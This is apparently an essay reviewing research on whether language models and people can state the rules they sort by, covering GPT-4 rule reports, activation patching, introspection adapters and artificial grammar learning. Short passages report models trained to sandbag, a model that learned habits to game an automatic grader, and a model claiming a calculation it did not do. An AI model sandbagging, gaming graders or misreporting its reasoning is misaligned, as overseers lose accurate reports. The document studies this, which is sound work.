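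But the prompt had also changed. The 2025 version included an instruction to describe the best guess at the rule before labelling, which the first 2024 experiment did not. The second 2024 experiment is a closer comparison, and GPT-4 did no worse in 2025 than it did there. Its score was 98.7% in 2025 against 93.4% in 2024 for propositional rules, and 69.3% against 68.7% for first-order rules. The drop could therefore be another effect of asking for the rule, with no change in the model. But asking does not seem to have lowered the score for propositional rules in 2025, so the earlier fall there looks less like a general effect.

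The 2025 results do not include a match rate, so the 44.1% is still a single measurement of one model at one time. It is weak evidence of what later models can do.

### Whether people string features together

GPT-4 sorted about as well as people but stated longer rules than the Bayesian model, so Loo and colleagues raise the possibility that people do the same. On this view, people don't strongly prefer short rules, and they add another feature whenever a new example doesn't fit. They might also handle first-order rules without "all" or "there is", by adding more and more combinations of color, shape and size.

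Loo and colleagues say that the 2016 attempt to get people to state their rules failed, and that people may not hold the rules in a form they can express. They also suggest that different prompts or higher incentives might get people to give interpretable reports. This second possibility seems more worth pursuing, since ambiguous descriptions don't show that people have nothing more precise to say.

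Roman Feiman, a co-author of the study, told The Brown Daily Herald that both people and models eventually figure out the correct rule or something "very close". That is fair for many of GPT-4's propositional rules, but it is hard to reconcile with first-order reports that got 35% or 39% of the labels right. Nobody has counted how many of the rules people stated were correct or close.

People's labels give some indirect evidence. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, reanalysed the 2016 data with a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many internal connections. They first trained it to imitate a Bayesian model on 200,000 invented learning tasks, then trained it further on people's answers. The second stage made it much better at predicting people's answers to sequences it had not seen.

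The researchers then looked for the logical rules that best summarised the network's predictions before and after that second stage. The rules after it were simpler, with 2.2 fewer operations on average. Single features such as "blue" had more influence, and rules with "all" or "there is" had less. When the true rule was "the largest blue object in the set", for example, some people accepted a blue object that wasn't the largest.

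This supports half of the suggestion about people. They do seem to fall back on plain features when the true rule is first-order, as GPT-4 did, but they seem to use only a few, whereas GPT-4 combined many. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* reports a similar pattern on a different task, grid puzzles, where its reconstructions of people's wrong rules are mostly simpler than the right ones.

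Neither analysis uses what people said about their rules. Lake and colleagues also started with a model that favours short rules, so the candidates may have included very few long lists like GPT-4's. Their network predicts how a group of people will answer, which could hide longer rules that a few individuals hold.

### Newer models and a human comparison

*HERO'S JOURNEY* scored both people and newer models on stating hidden rules, but in a different task. The player of a text game must defeat a guardian and work out how to do so from accounts of earlier players. In one version, the guardian's class determines the weapon's size, and the guardian's role determines the weapon's color. Other versions hide steps the player must take, such as performing a ritual before or after buying the weapon.

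The designers chose accounts that together contain enough information to recover the rule. In the example, some guardians share a class but differ in role, so a careful reader can tell which trait affects size and which affects color.

The study tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, and seven people. On average, people outscored the strongest model by 13% on acting efficiently and by 30% on stating the rule. If people were especially bad at describing what they have learned, one would expect the gap to be smaller on stating the rule.

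Seven people are too few to estimate the human rate reliably, especially since two were linguists, who may be unusually good at stating rules. Several of the models were small or fast versions, and more capable ones have since appeared, so the size of the gap may change.

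## Whether a model's stated rule is the one it sorted by

GPT-4 wrote each rule before labelling, so its 96.3% consistency can't show whether it was already sorting by the rules it stated. To find out, an experimenter has to change something in the text or inside the model and see what else changes. Kang attempted this in *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a preliminary report from Brown University on tasks like the wudsy one.

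### From the examples to the label and the report

Suppose the hidden rule is "not a circle". A model reads some labelled objects, calls a small blue triangle wudsy and states the rule correctly. Kang draws several diagrams of how this could come about. The main possibilities are:

| Route | What depends on what | Telling intervention |
|---|---|---|
| One shared rule | Examples → rule → both label and report | Change the rule inside the model, and the label and report change together |
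| Two separate rules | Examples → one rule → label; examples → another rule → report | Change the state behind the label, and the report stays the same |
| Report built from the label | Examples and label → report | Change the written label, and the report changes |
| Label built from the report | Examples → report → label | Change the written report, and the label changes |

Even if the label and the report come from the same rule, changing that rule won't always change the label. If someone replaced "not a circle" with "blue" inside the model, the report should change, but the blue triangle would still be wudsy because it fits both rules. When a change to the rule does flip the label, the report should change too.

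The routes can also combine. A model with one shared rule may still revise its report when someone swaps its label, because the swapped label looks like new evidence. Swapping the label can therefore show that the label influences the report, but it can't rule out a shared rule.

The model may also not have settled on any rule by the time it labels the triangle. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar case, a game in which a model is supposed to keep one of ten options secret. When the model's context contained no choice, its later answers were spread across the ten options. Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so the model had no particular choice to reveal. When the context did contain a secret choice, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

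An experimenter could run the same check on rules by stopping a conversation just after the model gives its label, then asking for the rule in twenty separate copies of that conversation. If the stated rules did not all apply to the same cases, the model had not yet settled on a rule to report.

Some models may succeed without using a rule. In one version of *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a guardian's class determines whether its role affects the weapon's size or its color. Models did best on this version when they had read only some of the accounts needed to work out the rule, and worse when they had read more. This is the pattern expected from guessing among the weapons already mentioned, which works better when there are few of them. In most other versions, performance improved until the accounts were sufficient to identify the rule, as one would expect of a learner using it.

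### Copying internal states between runs

Kang used activation patching to look for a shared rule. A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and processes them through a stack of layers, computing a list of numbers called activations for each token at each layer. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another. If the output changes, the copied numbers carried information that the output depended on.

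Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, measure the effect as a difference in probability:

effect of a patch = P(answer | disturbed run with the patch) − P(answer | disturbed run).

For example, if a disturbance lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.2 and a patch from the undisturbed run raises it to 0.7, the patch has an effect of 0.5.

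Patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, can transfer something like a rule between prompts. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a model had to complete patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. With one example in the prompt, it was right 17% of the time. Patching in activations from a run with ten examples raised this to 88%. Patching only the components that retrieve the final answer raised it to 67%, so the rest of the gain seems to come from earlier steps that work out the pattern. The natural next step would be to ask the patched model to state the rule.

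Kang asked the model to give a label and then a rule, so the written rule could not have shaped the label. For each rule, Kang first used a run where the model labelled the test object correctly and gave a plausible rule. In a second run, Kang disturbed the model's representations of the example labels until the model gave the opposite answer. Kang then copied activations between the runs, a few tokens and layers at a time.

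For the rules "not a circle" and "blue or a circle", some patches changed the label, but none changed both the label and the stated rule. Kang takes this as strong evidence that the model didn't use a single representation for both.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, which comes from one run for each of two rules. For "not a circle", the patches that mattered were in early layers, at the tokens describing the test object. Those activations may have encoded only information about that object, such as that earlier triangles were wudsy. Changing them could flip the label without affecting a rule the model stored elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a failed patch does not prove a state is irrelevant, because a model may have a backup route or spread the information over many activations.

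The report could also have changed only if the model already stated different rules in the two runs, and Kang does not show that it did. Disturbing the labels may just have confused the model. When Yeo and colleagues added random noise to a small Gemma model's input, it gave two opposite answers similar probabilities, whereas replacing words clearly reversed its preference. Kang could similarly relabel the same objects according to "not a triangle". If the model then stated "not a circle" in one run and "not a triangle" in the other, Kang would have two definite rules to exchange.

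### Changing the object or the label

Kang's other tests changed only the text. In one, the model saw the same 15 examples twice, followed by a different test object each time. The true rule gives both objects the same label. Across five rules, with ten sets of examples each, the stated rule changed meaningfully about 80% of the time. The new object came without a correct label, so a learner with a settled rule would have no reason to change it.

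Kang reports no control in which the model saw the same object twice, so some of the 80% may be ordinary variation between answers. The model may also have labelled one of the two objects wrongly and then adjusted its rule to fit. Kang concludes that the test object influences the rule behind the label, but Kang measured only the stated rule.

In the other test, Kang let the model label an object, swapped the label for its opposite and then let the model state the rule. The stated rule changed about 90% of the time on average, so it depended on the written label. But a careful reasoner might also change the rule, because if the text says that a triangle is not wudsy, the rule "not a circle" no longer fits all the labels.

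People also accept altered records of their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained why. Four times each, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. Some then praised features of the substituted response, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

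Wu also told fifteen language models, calmly and falsely, that they had preferred the other response. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. When the models had first given only a label, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of them, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still nearly always detected the false claim.

Kang's model had a harder task because its original label was no longer in the text, so it could have detected the swap only by working out the label again. Models seldom report this kind of tampering. When the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) replaced words in the output of 19 models, the models reported outside tampering in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Their next-word predictions reflected the swap, but they tended to explain it as a typo or a playful choice of their own.

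*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer it could see, but that this bias largely disappeared when the answer was attributed to another model. Kang could likewise attribute the swapped label to another model to test why the label affects the report. If the report changed just as often, the model would probably be treating the label as evidence. If it changed less often, the model had been sticking to what it treated as its own answer.

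### Larger models

All three causal tests used a small Llama 3.1 model. Kang had already found that small models struggled to label objects and state a rule in the same answer, although they labelled well when asked only to label. If a model can't form a usable rule under these conditions, its label and its report can't come from the same rule.

Two larger models, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B, stated rules better than GPT-4 had, though the scores are not strictly comparable. GPT-4's score was the average share of labels its rules got right, while the Llama models' score was the share of rules that captured the correct labels. This difference should have favored GPT-4, because a partly correct rule got partial credit under its scoring but presumably counted as wrong for the Llama models. However, ChatGPT graded the Llama rules and may have made mistakes.

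Kang expects that in larger models, changing the label by altering the model's internal state will usually change the stated rule too. This is reasonable because these models can keep track of both the label and the rule at once, but the project had not tested it. Larger models should also be better at constructing a good rule after the fact, so their higher scores don't show whether they sorted by the rule they state.

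### Rules learned by training

In all these experiments the examples stay in the prompt, so a model can reread them when asked for the rule. Fine-tuning, further training that adjusts a model's weights, allows a stricter test. An experimenter could train a model to accept everything except circles, remove the examples and ask what it accepts. A correct answer would then have to come from the changes training made to the model. Even then, the model might not have inspected its own rule, because it could have generated a few objects, labelled them and generalised from the results.

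Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned a model in this way but kept the examples. They used 29 types of rule about short strings of words, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They first tested models without this fine-tuning, putting 64 labelled strings in the prompt and using the three types of rule each model classified best. The small GPT-3 model Curie stated the rule correctly in 1 of 96 attempts (1%), the full GPT-3 in 7 (7%) and GPT-4 in 69 (72%). GPT-4 was right every time when it had to choose between two candidate rules, so part of its difficulty was producing the rule unaided.

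They then fine-tuned GPT-3 until it classified strings, including ones altered to mislead it, almost perfectly under ten types of rule. When asked to state the rules, it failed in all 200 attempts. But its prompts still contained 32 labelled strings, and the specific word in the rule varied from prompt to prompt, so the model had to work out part of the rule from the examples each time. It could have used the same examples to answer the question. The result shows that learning to sort the strings did not enable the model to state the rule, but it is little evidence about whether a model can report a rule that exists only in its weights.

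Training GPT-3 on correct explanations of other rules helped only a little. It still scored 0% on seven of the ten rule types, and its best score was 40%. It often named the right word but the wrong condition. For the rule "contains the word 'bat' at least 3 times", it wrote "Repeats the word 'bat' and contains the word 'bat'". Sherburn and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that fine-tuning may have attached a simple classifier to the end of the model's processing, where the model could not put it into words.

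Later experiments asked models about their behaviour without showing them examples of it. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuned models could describe behaviours they had learned implicitly, although no one had trained them to describe themselves. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a rank-1 adapter, a very small set of added weights, was enough to produce such self-descriptions. A single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations, could reproduce the full behavioural effect.

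This suggests a simple way for behaviour and report to share a cause. A vector that pushes a model towards everything risky could make it choose risky bets and also describe itself as a risk-taker. The report would depend on the right internal state without requiring the model to examine it. It is less clear that one general push could produce an exact statement of an arbitrary rule such as "blue or small".

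Unaided reports of trained behaviour remain unreliable. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned Qwen3 models correctly described their new behaviour less than 10% of the time, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The researchers then made many copies of a model, gave each a known behaviour and trained one shared adapter to make every copy describe its own behaviour. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the weights of copy *i* as θ_i = θ_0 + τ_i, where θ_0 are the original weights and τ_i is the change from fine-tuning. The adapter learns to put the effects of τ_i into words.

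With the adapter, the smallest Qwen3 model described behaviours that were new to the adapter 37.7% of the time, and the largest 77.3%. Some of the behaviours were close to hidden rules, such as always choosing the cheapest home. For these, the researchers removed explicit mentions of the rule from the fine-tuning examples so that the models could not repeat a sentence they had practised.

The adapter did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of behaviour and often reported behaviours the model did not have. Two models that another team had trained to underperform on purpose admitted to something of the kind in 33% of their responses, but similar models without that training did so in 15.8% of theirs. Another model had learned dozens of habits that all served to win high scores from an automatic grader. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 habits, up from two, but never mentioned their shared aim.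 In a rule-learning task, this would be like listing many objects that fit the rule without stating the rule.

Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter draws out knowledge the models already have. In support, they found that adding one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. They do not claim this is introspection in the strict sense, and the adapter may supply some of the link between the internal change and the words. Other researchers have trained models to report how heavily they weigh each feature of a choice, and that training may also supply some of the link between the models' internal workings and their reports.

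Evidence is mixed on whether models predict their own behaviour better than outside observers do. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found no such advantage when models predicted behaviour such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04 when models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead did just as well, at 0.28. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour it was predicting.

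Fine-tuning a model on an arbitrary rule would avoid one weakness of that comparison. General knowledge about AI can help a model predict whether a model will give in to pressure, but not work out that one particular copy accepts everything except circles. Experimenters could train several copies on different rules and ask each copy about itself and the others. Correct answers would then be much harder to explain as good guesses about models in general.

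### Explanations of individual answers

Research on explanations also shows that models can describe processes they did not use. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the work, the model said it had used a calculator on one difficult problem, but the trace showed that it had guessed. When the researchers supplied an expected answer, the model worked backwards from it while writing what looked like a check. This resembles a model working out its stated rule from the label.

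Yeo and colleagues used patching to measure how much each token and layer affected a model's answer and the explanation that followed, then scored the similarity of the two patterns. On commonsense questions, the middle-sized Gemma 2 model scored 18 out of 100 before chat training and 39 after it, while the largest model rose only from 34 to 37. The score is indirect evidence of faithfulness, since an answer and a made-up explanation can both depend on the same words in the question.

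Poor judgement is also weak evidence that a model's explanation is unfaithful. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged writers' ages, learned the correct answers and then explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence, yet it referred to stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model. The study treats this as a sign that such explanations are plausible text rather than an account of the model's reasoning. But DeepSeek V4 may have relied on stereotypes and correctly said so, or it may have recognised the mistake only after seeing the answer. We can't tell which from its accuracy.

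*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a more direct test, in which other models predict how a model will answer altered versions of a question, with and without that model's own explanation. The gain in accuracy measures how informative the explanation is, and the explanations did make the predictions more accurate. For rule reports, the predicting models should also be given a rule that someone else inferred from the same labels, to show whether the model's own rule adds anything.

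## People who sort letter strings well and cannot say how

Psychologists have spent decades studying people who appear to use rules they cannot state, the reverse of a language model that states a rule it never used. Much of the evidence comes from artificial grammar learning, a task in which people study strings of letters built by hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow those rules. Arthur Reber, the psychologist who introduced the task in 1967, called this kind of learning implicit, meaning that people learn something abstract without being aware of what they are learning. The standard example is a first language, whose grammar most speakers follow without being able to describe it.

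If Reber was right, a match rate could badly understate what people have learned, because someone could have the correct rule and still fail to put it into words.

### A small grammar

The hidden rules take the form of a finite-state grammar, a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. A string is grammatical if someone can spell it by following arrows from the start to an exit. A cut-down grammar might have two routes:

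- M, then any number of T's or none, then V, and then either stop or add a final T
- V, then X, then M, then stop

This grammar produces MVT, MTTV, MTTTVT and VXM. It can't produce MXVT, because X never follows M. The grammars in real experiments have more branches and loops, so they produce many more strings.

Participants first study a few letter strings that follow a grammar, often by memorising them. The instructions usually don't mention the grammar and discourage people from analysing the strings, according to Perruchet's handbook chapter *Implicit Learning*. The experimenter then tells participants that the strings followed rules and asks them to sort new ones. They typically do better than chance but can't state the rules.

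In Reber's 1967 experiment, participants classified about 35 of 44 new strings correctly (79%), compared with the 22 expected by chance. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, accept that those participants could not report the grammar but dispute that they had learned it.

### Rules or fragments

Reber and Lewis tried in 1977 to show that people do learn the grammar. Participants studied some of its strings and then unscrambled sets of letters to make the remaining ones. The frequencies of letter pairs in their answers were closer to those in the whole grammar than to those in the study strings. The opposite would be expected if participants had learned only the pair frequencies in the study strings, so they seemed to know something about strings they had never seen.

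The study strings and the correct answers together make up the whole grammar, however, so this result was almost bound to occur. Suppose TT occurs 12 times in the whole grammar, VT 10 times and XM 4 times. If the study strings contain 9, 3 and 2 of these, the correct answers must contain 3, 7 and 2. The answers then correlate at 0.45 with the whole grammar and at −0.20 with the study strings, however the solver arrived at them. In general, if *S* is the count of each pair in the study strings, *A* its count in the answers and *G* = *S* + *A* its count in the whole grammar, then

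cov(*A*, *G*) = cov(*A*, *S*) + var(*A*).

The answers therefore always covary more with the whole grammar, unless every letter pair is equally common in them. Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau (1992), in *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, confirmed this by giving people only a list of letter pairs to study. The same pattern of correlations appeared, although nobody could learn the higher-level rules from such a list.

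A learner could sort many strings correctly by knowing only which pairs of letters are legal. In the small grammar, the legal pairs are MT, TT, TV, MV, VT, VX and XM. Someone who knows only these will reject MXVT, because MX is not among them, but will accept MVXM, which the grammar can't produce even though all its pairs are legal. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, tested people on both kinds of fault. On a scale where zero means random answers, participants scored 22 at detecting illegal pairs but only 7 at detecting legal pairs in an illegal order.

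Servan-Schreiber and Anderson found something similar in the same year with longer fragments. Participants wrongly accepted 26% of strings that broke up a familiar fragment and 50% of strings that put familiar fragments in the wrong order. They accepted only 70% of the grammatical strings they had already studied, so their memory for the fragments was far from complete.

Participants could also recognise the pairs. When Perruchet and Pacteau showed them letter pairs on their own, only three of the 25 old pairs seemed less familiar than any new one. A simple model that judged strings by the frequency of their pairs did about as well as the participants, though the participants were also sensitive to how strings began and ended. Most of the 79% could therefore come from knowledge that people can easily express when asked.

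### Reasons for each judgement

In *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) had 50 undergraduates study strings from a grammar, with 15 others as controls. As they judged each new string, they marked the letters they thought made it right or wrong. Someone who marks MX as the reason MXVT is wrong is in effect stating a small rule, "strings with MX are wrong".

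These small rules predicted people's judgements "without significant residual", leaving no statistically detectable accuracy for unconscious knowledge to explain. Dulany and colleagues concluded that each person had a "correlated grammar", a personal collection of conscious rules. Each rule covered only some strings and many were sometimes wrong, but together they overlapped with the real grammar enough to produce good judgements.

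Reber, Allen and Regan objected in 1985. According to Shanks and St. John, the argument on their side is that unconscious knowledge can contaminate such answers. A participant might reject MXVT because it feels wrong, without knowing why, then look for the strangest letters and mark MX. The marks would fit the judgements perfectly even though they played no part in producing them. Similarly, a model can build its report from a label it has already given.

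In *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment* (1985), Dulany, Carlson and Dewey rejected the criticism and defended asking participants at the moment of judgement rather than relying on recall. This deals with forgetting, but the letters a participant marks as the reason a second after judging can still be a rationalisation. An experimenter could tell a second person, who had studied the same strings, only that the participant had rejected MXVT, and ask which letters were probably to blame. If that person marked the same letters as often as the participant did, the participant's marks would not be evidence of introspection.

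An earlier experiment suggests that people often have no reason ready. In 1978 Reber and Allen asked participants to justify their judgements as they made them, and got justifications for only 821 of 2,000 strings. About 30% of these concerned the first two letters. Participants were right 81.2% of the time after observing the study strings, and 72.4% after learning to pair each string with the name of a city. If each kind of training accounted for half the judgements, about 1,536 were correct. Even if all 821 justified judgements were correct, participants were right about 61% of the time on the other strings. Something they didn't mention was guiding them, though they might have mentioned it under closer questioning.

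### Instructing another person

Mathews and colleagues (1989) measured how much of their knowledge learners could put into words. They interrupted learners during training and asked them to tell an imaginary partner how to pick out grammatical strings. Other people then took the test with those instructions but no training. The learners outperformed these people, so the instructions had left out some of what the learners knew.

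This is a better measure than asking a judge whether the instructions match the grammar, because it gives credit for partial and oddly worded rules as long as they work. It also suggests a score:

share carried by the words = (listener's accuracy − chance) / (learner's accuracy − chance).

If a learner scored 80%, a listener using the learner's explanation scored 65%, and a guesser scored 50%, the explanation would have conveyed half of the learner's advantage over guessing. Giving a stranger the rule "tallest" would immediately show whether they could use it to sort a set with a tie for tallest.

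But the missing half need not be unconscious. Shanks and St. John point out that the learners had to recall everything without cues, which rarely brings out everything a person knows. The learners' instructions consisted mainly of legal letter pairs and other short sequences, sometimes with positions, and a learner with dozens of these in mind will probably leave many out. The listener may also misunderstand the instructions or forget them. To measure how much is lost this way, an experimenter could give some listeners a complete and correct description of the grammar. If they got only 85% right, we should not expect a learner's instructions to produce a higher score.

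### Asking for the right thing, sensitively enough

Shanks and St. John set two conditions that an experiment must meet before participants' poor reports can count as evidence of unconscious learning. Their Information Criterion requires the experimenter to ask for the information that actually influenced the person's behaviour. Their Sensitivity Criterion requires the question to bring out all the relevant conscious knowledge. Experimenters can come closer to meeting the second criterion by making the question as similar as possible to the performance test, so that both provide the same reminders.

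Suppose a learner of the small grammar says, "MT is a good start, and I never saw an X straight after an M." A scorer looking for the two routes would mark this as a failure. But if the learner sorts by familiar pairs, the report is accurate, and the experiment fails the Information Criterion because the scorer was looking for the wrong thing. In the terms used for rule reports, the learner's statement would then be faithful but not truth-equivalent to the grammar.

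A 1987 experiment by Lewicki and colleagues shows how much partial knowledge of a rule can help. Participants pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen contained a target. Its positions on the first, third, fourth and sixth trials of a sequence together determined its position on the seventh. Over thousands of sequences, participants became faster on the seventh trial, but none came close to reporting a rule. To count as aware, they had to give a complete set of four positions and the seventh position it produced. When the target was in quarter A on the sixth trial, it was twice as likely to appear next in A or D as in B or C. Someone who had noticed only this could have prepared for the correct half of the screen in two-thirds of those sequences, and Lewicki and colleagues would still have classed them as unaware.

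Our letter-string learner didn't mention that M follows VX, perhaps because it didn't come to mind. The Sensitivity Criterion applies to such omissions. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, tested for them by showing people the beginning of a string and asking which letters could come next. The learner might pick M immediately when shown "VX…". People's judgements about these isolated parts were enough to account for how they classified whole strings. Their free descriptions correlated with their classifications but contained less information. The continuation test was also more sensitive than the classification test.

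A defender of unconscious learning can again reply that people may pick the right letter on a hunch. Shanks and St. John think this unlikely, since choosing a continuation with no time pressure looks like a typical case of conscious reflection. They admit that treating the test as a pure measure of conscious knowledge is a strong assumption. It seems too strong, because people can take their time over a choice and still make it on a hunch. But their counterargument is also hard to answer. If every test sensitive enough to detect the knowledge is suspect because people might answer on a hunch, no experiment could separate unconscious knowledge from conscious knowledge that a vague question failed to bring out.

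Neither side denies that people perform better than their unaided descriptions would suggest. Shanks and St. John compare this gap to the ordinary difference between recognising something and recalling it. The gap matters for comparing rule reports even if they are right that all the knowledge is conscious. A person who picks M after VX hasn't stated a rule, so a match rate based on free descriptions will still be low.

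Asking people during learning is not a simple solution, because the question can change what they know. In a study by Baeyens and colleagues, participants who only watched pairs of pictures later seemed aware of 18% of the pairings, while those who also reported their expectations as they watched seemed aware of 77%. Writing a rule after set 5 of the "wudsy" task may likewise have changed how people learned the later sets.

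### New alphabets and feelings of familiarity

The best evidence that people learn more than fragments comes from experiments that change the symbols. Altmann and colleagues had people study letter strings, then judge tone sequences that followed the same grammar, with a particular tone in place of each letter. People could not rely on familiar letter pairs, but they still did better than chance, with about 5% more correct answers than without the training.

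Shanks and St. John accept that this shows some abstraction. They suggest that people may just have noticed that the first two symbols are never the same, which they could probably report if asked. The effect is small, so this is plausible, but it remains a guess until an experimenter asks. Mathews and colleagues also found that switching to new letters doubled the error rate of people who had trained on a single set, which would be strange if those people relied only on an abstract grammar.

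Evidence for a separate unconscious system would be stronger if something helped one kind of learning and harmed the other. Hayes and Broadbent claimed to have found this in 1988, with a computer "person" whose friendliness participants tried to control. Its attitude ranged from 1 (very unfriendly) to 12 (loving). Under the immediate rule, its attitude was the participant's latest choice minus 2, plus a random −1, 0 or 1. Under the delayed rule, the same formula used the choice before that. People learned to control both versions, but described the immediate rule accurately and the delayed one very poorly. When the researchers changed −2 to +2, people who were also generating random letters or digits had more trouble adjusting to the immediate rule, whereas people with no second task had more trouble with the delayed one.

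Green and Shanks could not reproduce this reversal in 1993. The difference in the descriptions is still interesting because the two rules use the same arithmetic. A delay of one turn may be enough to make a rule hard to state, perhaps because people tend to look for the cause of a reply in what they just did.

Scott and Dienes defend unconscious knowledge in a more recent reply, *The Conscious, the Unconscious, and Familiarity*, which examines what guides people when they think they are guessing. They asked people how familiar each string felt. Strings that were objectively more similar to the study strings felt more familiar, and these feelings predicted people's judgements even when they had no confidence in those judgements. Familiarity therefore helped people guess better than chance.

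This allows a position between Reber's and his critics'. The feeling is conscious, so a participant can report it, but they may not know which features of the string caused it or that it is a reliable guide. "It looked familiar" could then be a completely faithful account of a judgement without giving a rule that another person could use. That account resembles the report in which GPT-4 described reusing earlier labels.

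### Language models learning invented languages

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) ran three classic artificial-language experiments on two OpenAI models. One was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and the other was o3-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, which they ran at its low effort setting. They then asked the models what patterns they had noticed.

The first experiment used invented nouns, such as "mawg", whose plural was "mawgka". Most of the plurals in the text ended in "-ka", but some nouns had their own endings. Five of the nine nouns were regular in one version of the language, and only three were in the other. The models then had to form the plurals of six new nouns.

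| | "-ka" on new nouns, 5 of 9 regular | "-ka" on new nouns, 3 of 9 regular | Runs that named "-ka" as regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65.0% | 51.7% | not reported |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% | not reported |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% | 10 of 15, then 7 of 15 |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% | 0 of 15, then 0 of 15 |

The o3-mini results resemble those of adults, who used "-ka" about as often as they had encountered it. GPT-4o used it much less. Like the children, it hardly used the ending when most nouns were irregular, but when most were regular, it used the ending less consistently than the children did.

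Ma and Xu asked each model how it had decided on its answers, then asked it to say more about the patterns it had observed. The first question is about the model's own process and the second is about the language, but they scored the answers together. A run of o3-mini could therefore get credit for finding "-ka" in the text when asked, even if it had not used "-ka" as a rule earlier. When most nouns were irregular, runs that named "-ka" tended to have used it more (correlation 0.66). This suggests a link between behaviour and report, but the model's earlier answers were part of the conversation, so it may simply have described them.

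GPT-4o detected some regularity in eight of its 30 runs but never identified the right ending. Its use of "-ka" resembles people's use of patterns they can't state, but a model copying a mixture of endings would also use "-ka" some of the time. The evidence is also weaker than the number of runs suggests, because Ma and Xu used only three orderings of the text, five times each, and set GPT-4o's temperature to zero, which makes repeated answers nearly identical.

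In the second experiment, each sentence had two phrases, each made up of a marker followed by a content word. "Alt" went with words such as "deech", and "erd" with words such as "hift", so "alt deech erd hift" and "erd hift alt deech" were correct, but "alt hift erd deech" was not. People almost never accepted a sentence with the words in the wrong order, but they often accepted wrong pairings. When there were only two markers, and each was therefore very frequent, people on average accepted 12.6 of 48 incorrect sentences and rejected 3.2 of 48 correct ones.

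The models made the opposite mistake. Neither accepted any incorrect sentences, but GPT-4o rejected about 40% of the correct ones, and o3-mini rejected nearly all of them. Comparing total errors hides this difference, because GPT-4o's total was close to the human average. Unlike the models, people also improved over four rounds of testing and did better with the more frequent markers.

GPT-4o could explain which words were markers and partly explain their order, but it never stated which markers went with which words. Ma and Xu describe its explanations as mirroring its judgements. This is true of phrase order, since some runs recognised only one of the two correct orders, which would help explain the correct sentences it rejected. But GPT-4o also rejected every sentence with a wrong pairing and accepted most of the correct ones, so its judgements contained information about the pairings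 that its explanations lacked. It may just have checked whether each two-word phrase was familiar. In the 24 study sentences, each correct phrase occurs four times on average and the wrong ones never occur. If so, GPT-4o was doing roughly what people do with letter pairs, and asking it about familiar phrases might have produced a better answer than asking about patterns.

In many runs, o3-mini reported that it had accepted only exact matches with the study sentences. In one, it wrote, "I did not derive a concise or precise set of rules." This fits its almost uniform rejections, but it is also the obvious explanation for anyone looking back over a long list of rejections. When Ma and Xu asked it to correct faulty sentences, it succeeded on nearly all of them by referring to the examples. So it had the information it needed to sort well but hadn't used it. Its judgements understated what it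 could work out, whereas with Reber's participants the descriptions did.

The third experiment, the closest to Reber's, used letter strings from an easier and a harder finite-state grammar. Participants and models judged strings and learned after each one whether they were right. Like people, both models improved with practice and did better on the easier grammar, although the models saw only 120 strings and people saw 480.

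Afterwards Ma and Xu gave the models the same seven questions people had answered, such as which letters usually come first and which are likely to follow X. These questions come closer to meeting the Information Criterion than a request for the grammar would, because they ask about fragments. Models and people both answered better about the easier grammar. But people chose from a list of options, while models had to produce their own answers. Recognition is usually easier than recall, so the scores can't show whether models or people were better at reporting what they had learned.

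### When the examples stay in view

Reber's participants had to describe strings they could no longer see. A model with the examples in its prompt can reread them, so forgetting is much less likely to explain a poor report, and failure to state a rule is more surprising than it would be in a person working from memory. The model can also work out a new rule when asked, however it sorted the strings before, so stating a rule successfully is weaker evidence than it would be for that person that the rule had guided the sorting.

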